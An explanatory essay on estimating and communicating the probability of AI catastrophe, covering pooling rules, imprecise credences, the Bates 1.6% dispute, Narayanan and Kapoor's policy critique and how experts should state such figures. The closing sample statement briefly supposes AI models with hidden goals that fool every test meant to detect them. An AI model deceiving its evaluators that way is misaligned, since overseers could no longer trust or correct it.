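Other people need a compromise so that they can act together. It seems fair to choose the figure closest to everyone's opinions, but which figure is closest depends on how they measure closeness. The mean has the smallest total squared distance from the individual answers, and the median has the smallest total distance. The logarithmic pool is closest by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory.

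The choice of average can decide what the group does. Suppose a safety programme is worth its cost only if the risk is above 20%. The three people would fund it if they used the mean of 33.7%, but not if they used the logarithmic pool of 17.8% or the median of 10%. If they voted, they would reject it by two to one.

Sometimes the decision is the same under every rule. Growiec and Prettner (2026) model a benevolent planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* and find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in AI safety. If they are right, the choice between 5% and 14.4% doesn't affect whether to make such investments, though it might affect how much to spend.

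A single pooled number is a poor way to describe disagreement. Reporting both the mean and the median is more informative, because the gap between a mean of 14.4% and a median of 5% shows that some researchers gave much higher answers than most. Readers would still need to know how many people gave each answer to tell whether opinion is split into two camps or spread gradually.

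## Single numbers, ranges and what a public estimate tells its hearers

An average of many people's probabilities hides how much they disagree, and one person's probability hides how much evidence is behind it. Suppose one person has tossed a coin 1,000 times and seen 500 heads, and another has just found a bent coin and hasn't tossed it yet. If both began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, Laplace's rule gives each of them a 50% probability of heads on the next toss. Each coin then lands heads ten times in a row. The first person's probability rises to 50.5% (511/1,012), and the second person's rises to 92% (11/12).

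Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its weight. New relevant evidence adds weight even if it lowers the probability or leaves it unchanged. A credence is firm, or "resilient" as philosophers often call it, if new information would move it little. Credences with more weight are usually firmer, but a credence can be firm against one kind of evidence and not another. If someone tests a coin a thousand times, finds it fair, then tosses it again and covers it, more test tosses would barely move their 50% credence that it landed heads, but one look at the covered coin would move it to 0 or 100%.

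Keynes doubted that weight mattered much in practice. He had a point about choices that nobody can postpone, because the owners of the two coins should pay the same price for a ticket on the next toss. Weight matters more if they can experiment first, because the owner of the bent coin would learn a lot from ten tosses and the owner of the tested coin almost nothing.

### Credences as sets

Some philosophers think that a person with very little evidence should hold a set of probabilities, such as everything from 0.1% to 30%, rather than a single number. The set is like a committee whose members each hold a precise probability and revise it by Bayes' theorem. She counts one event as more probable than another only if every member does.

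She still has to act when the members disagree. One rule, for which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms in 1989, is to choose the option whose worst expected value across the members' estimates is best. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and a safety programme costs 5 units and halves the risk. At a risk of r, the expected loss is 100r without the programme and 50r + 5 with it, so the programme is worth its cost if r is above 10%. The most worried member, at 30%, expects to lose 30 units without the programme and 20 with it. The member at 0.1% expects to lose 0.1 units without it and 5.05 with it. Both worst cases come from the member at 30%, so under this rule she chooses the programme. The main complaint about the rule is that, in this choice, she acts exactly like someone who is sure of 30%.

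Sets also behave strangely when people learn things. Suppose her probability for some claim ranges from 10% to 90%, and a friend knows whether the claim is true. The friend takes a fair coin and writes "true" on one side and "false" on the other, putting the correct word on the heads side. She can't see which side is heads. The friend tosses the coin, and it lands with "true" facing up. It has therefore landed heads if and only if the claim is true. For a member who gives the claim a probability of p,

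P(heads | "true" faces up) = 0.5p / (0.5p + 0.5(1 − p)) = p.

Her probability of heads was exactly 50% before she looked, and it now ranges from 10% to 90%. If "false" had landed facing up, each member would have moved to 1 − p, which gives the same range. Philosophers call this widening dilation. She knew it would happen whatever she saw. Under the worst-case rule, a ticket paying $1 on heads is worth 50 cents to her before she looks and 10 cents afterwards, so she might pay not to look.

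James Joyce defended dilation in 2010. Once she has looked, heads and the claim must have the same probability. The coin toss gave her no information about the claim, so it would be odd for her probability for the claim to become exactly 50%. Her earlier 50% also lies within the later range, so she satisfies van Fraassen's General Reflection Principle. This makes dilation easier to accept as a description of her beliefs, but paying to avoid free information is still a poor way to make decisions.

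In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga argued that credences should be sharp, meaning single numbers. Suppose a person whose probability for an AI treaty ranges from 10% to 90% is offered two bets, one right after the other. The first loses her $10 if there is a treaty and wins her $15 if there isn't. The second wins her $15 if there is a treaty and loses her $10 if there isn't. Together they guarantee her $5, so refusing both is foolish. Anyone with a sharp credence would take at least one, because the first is favourable at any probability below 60% and the second at any probability above 40%. But the worst-case rule tells her to refuse each bet, because each has an expected value of −$7.50 at the least favourable probability in her range.

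One reply is that she should judge the bets together. If she knows the second is coming, she can see that accepting the first will lead her to accept the second and collect $5 for certain, while refusing the first will leave her with nothing. Under the worst-case rule, she should then take both. This answers Elga if she knows the whole series in advance, but not if the second offer comes as a surprise, and governments rarely know which choices about AI they will face next.

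### Probabilities of probabilities

A set gives no weights to its members. If a person can weigh them, she is back to a single number. Suppose she is evenly split between two hypotheses about AI, one on which the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% and one on which it is 30%. Her credence in catastrophe is

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 30% = 15.05%.

In a single decision about the safety programme, she should act like someone with a firm estimate of 15.05%. Each has an expected loss of 15.05 units without the programme and about 12.5 with it, so both should pay for it.

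They would value research differently. If a study could show her which hypothesis is true before she decides, she would skip the programme at 0.1%, losing 0.1 units on average, and buy it at 30%, losing 20 on average. Her expected loss would fall to 10.05 units, so the study is worth about 2.5 units to her. It is worth nothing to the person with a firm estimate of 15.05%, who has no such hypotheses to choose between.

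People who state a range in public rarely explain what the range represents. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, reports that Emmett Shear, briefly head of OpenAI in 2023, oscillates between 5% and 50%. He might have no precise opinion within that range, he might think the true chance lies somewhere in it, or he might feel differently from one day to the next. Readers can work out a single probability only under the second reading, and only if they know how much weight he gives each value in the range.

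### The dispute over Bates's 1.6%

Different ways of summarising such a spread can give estimates that differ severalfold. Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, followed a model by Joe Carlsmith and divided the path to catastrophe into six steps. The first is strong incentives to build advanced AI, and the last is a permanent loss of human power that counts as a catastrophe. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk how probable each step was, assuming that someone builds AI of this kind and that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gives 18.7%.

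Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each multiplying together six answers, one drawn at random from the respondents for each step. The median result was just under 3%, the ordinary mean was about 9.7%, and around 5% of the results were 50% or higher. The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, like the logarithmic pool.

The results bunch at the low end because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% leaves that unchanged. But this effect lowers the median, not the mean. Suppose there are only two steps, and each is equally likely to get an answer of 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their mean is 25%, the same as if everybody had answered 50% both times. (The 18.7% is above 9.7% because Bates averaged the answers to each step by their odds.)

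Critics of the essay argued that the mean is the figure to bet on. The law of total probability supports them if the simulations represent equally likely hypotheses about the risk. Results of 50% or higher make up 5% of the simulations, so they alone contribute at least 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, to the overall probability, which therefore exceeds 1.6%.

A median can also mislead someone who has to act. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 40% chance that it is 30%, her median is 0.1% and her mean is about 12%. A government that used the median would ignore the 40% chance that the risk is 30%. In a note on scoring rules, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that such rules reward forecasters for reporting the mean, but suggests that the median may be closer to what we ordinarily call a "true belief". Even if that is right,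 it isn't a reason to base decisions on the median.

Bates emphasized the whole distribution more than the 1.6% figure, and compared planning for the average risk to selling trousers with 1.97 legs because people have 1.97 legs on average. A government could instead prepare one plan for a low risk and another for a high one. This is good advice if the government can find out in time which plan it needs, but if it has to choose before then, it needs the mean risk.

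The method has two deeper problems. First, it mixes answers from different people, which treats the steps as unrelated. Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle" when the steps are related. In the two-step example, suppose one person answered 10% to both questions and another 90%. Their own overall estimates are 1% and 81%, with a mean of 41%, but mixing their answers lowers the mean to 25%. Second, the model requires every step to happen for disaster to occur. If there are several separate routes to disaster, a single low answer no longer rules it out.

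### Whether governments should use the numbers

In 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the most thorough case against using these probabilities in policy, though they don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. They start from the liberal democratic principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts the open release of AI models therefore has to explain its decision, including any probability it relied on, to the companies and users who lose by it.

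Narayanan and Kapoor think that a forecaster could try to justify one in three ways, and that all three fail for AI:

- **Past cases.** Insurers estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers, and a different choice of comparison group might change the result by 20%. Extinction by AI has no comparison group that is nearly as good.
- **Theory.** Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, and data from nuclear tests help to estimate how big an impact would ruin the world's harvests. There is no comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop.
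- **Judgment.** In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts gave extinction by AI anything from 0.25% to 12%. Their written reasons were mostly speculation of a kind that anyone could produce.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record doesn't justify trusting her estimate of extinction risk, because skill at calling elections is no evidence of skill at forecasting extinction, and people can't detect exaggerated small risks from ordinary records. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

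Those enormous numbers depend on the mix of questions. If both forecasters faced 500 independent events, each with a true probability of one in a million, almost certainly none would happen. If each event instead had a 1% chance, the probability of none happening would be only 0.7%, so the exaggeration in a 1% forecast would soon be obvious. But a good record on rare events wouldn't show skill at forecasting extinction.

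Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, replied that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, but in vaguer language. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks by how much. When 23 NATO officers assigned probabilities to phrases such as "highly unlikely", their answers varied widely. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, commentators wrote that it probably wouldn't attack, and President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". The Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, so readers could see the danger growing.

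Hickman also imagines a sceptic who gives extinction a one in a million chance and a worrier who gives it 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic had given such an attack a 1% chance and now raises the estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. The worrier had given the attack 80% and moves to 10.2%. The sceptic's change breaks the rules of probability, because an event given a 1% chance can raise an estimate at most a hundredfold, which here means to one in ten thousand. The error still supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had moved from "extremely unlikely" to "very unlikely".

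Her reply shows that numbers improve discussion, but not that a government could justify 10% rather than 0.1% to people who would lose money or freedom under a policy based on that estimate. The Ukraine forecast also belonged to a large class of questions on which forecasters have a record. But a government can't avoid the issue by ignoring the estimates. If it rejects the safety programme that is worth its cost when the risk is above 10%, it acts as if the risk were lower. A commenter on the essay made a similar point, asking how anyone so uncertain could be confident that restrictions would do harm.

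Narayanan and Kapoor answer that those who want to restrict freedom have the burden of proof, and they recommend policies that would help at any plausible level of risk. The burden of proof is a political principle, and a person could accept it while putting the probability of catastrophe at 10%. This approach works well for policies that have small downsides and do some good in any case. It isn't enough to decide whether to pause AI development, which would have very large downsides if the risk is 0.1% and might be well worth it at 30%.

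### The argument after September 2026

Hubinger's post moved this dispute from policy papers to newspapers. An Irish Times headline about whether to invest in a pension, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), seems to have combined Hubinger's figure with Coxon's deadline. Wright mentions that Hubinger had earlier put the "chance of existential risk from AI" at around 80%. That figure had no ten-year deadline, and existential risk usually includes futures in which people survive but no longer hold power, so the two figures are compatible. Someone who saw only the percentages would probably think he had become much less worried.

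In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argues that a probability from the head of alignment science at Anthropic implies expertise and evidence that nobody has. Epidemiologists who gave figures during the COVID pandemic could study earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms. Gold wants researchers to explain publicly how things could go wrong without giving a number.

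In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and writer Tim Harford (2026) asks what the forecasts are for. People make predictions as small talk, to attract attention or to build a reputation, as well as to make better decisions. Even an accurate prediction may not help with decisions. Harford retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think about whether people would get it from mainframes or laptops. Similarly, a government that knew the risk of extinction was exactly 10% would not know what to do about it. But it would know roughly how much effort the problem deserved, just as the manufacturer at least knew that demand would grow.

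Defenders of the numbers reply that words hide larger disagreements. Liron Shapira, who hosts the online show *Doom Debates*, accepts that arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time, but he asks guests for a figure because many of them are far outside that range. The physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball could both have said, as Gold does, that AI "poses serious risks". When they debated, Tegmark gave more than 90% and Ball less than 0.1%, and Shapira thought this explained most of their disagreement about policy.

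Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, once called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower, use this to show that people interpret the same number in very different ways. But this difference came to light because Khan gave a number. If she had just called herself an optimist, most people would have misunderstood what she meant.

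The better objection is that a researcher can report a credence honestly and still mislead people about its basis. Valentine (2026) observes in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* that most probabilities people meet, such as rain forecasts and surgical risks, come from a well-understood procedure, so they reasonably assume the same when an expert gives one. If a financial adviser told you that your savings had a 0.05% chance of being wiped out and later admitted to guessing, you would be angry even if the guess had been sincere.

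Valentine considers four ways around this, each with a drawback. A researcher can explain that there are no good models before giving a number, but journalists will probably quote only the number. Saying "a small but serious chance" leaves out the numerical estimate, and quoting the median from a survey doesn't give the researcher's own opinion. Refusing to give a figure while calling the risk far too high conveys very little. The first option seems best because it is the only one that gives listeners both the researcher's opinion and a reason not to overrate it.

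### What to say with the number

A statement with everything a listener needs might go like this (the figures are invented):

> I think there is about a 10% probability that AI will kill every human by the end of 2036. That includes my guess about what governments will do. I think there is a one-in-three chance that someone will build superintelligence by then, and a 30% chance of extinction if they do. These numbers are my own judgment and don't come from a model or a record of past cases. Well-informed colleagues give anything from 0.1% to 50%. I would lower my estimate to about 4% if there were a reliable test for hidden goals, and raise it to 20% if there were clear evidence that new models can fool every such test.

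The first sentence specifies the event and the date, so nobody can later say the forecast came true because of a pandemic with many survivors. The next two give the conditions, so a listener who thinks superintelligence is certain by 2036 but agrees with the rest can work out that her own figure should be 30%. The speaker then gives the reasons for the estimate, which corrects the assumption that an expert must have calculated it.

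The last sentence describes how firm the estimate is by naming evidence that would change it. This is more useful than "I'm very uncertain", which could mean that the speaker has no precise opinion, that she is split between two hypotheses, or only that 10% is far from 0% and 100%. It also lets other people check whether she updates, and ask her why if the test arrives and she stays at 10%.

Few reporters would print all of that. Someone with room for one sentence could say, "My guess, with no model behind it, is a one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone by 2036." That sentence includes the event, the date and the grounds, but a reporter would have to ask about the conditions and what would change the speaker's mind.
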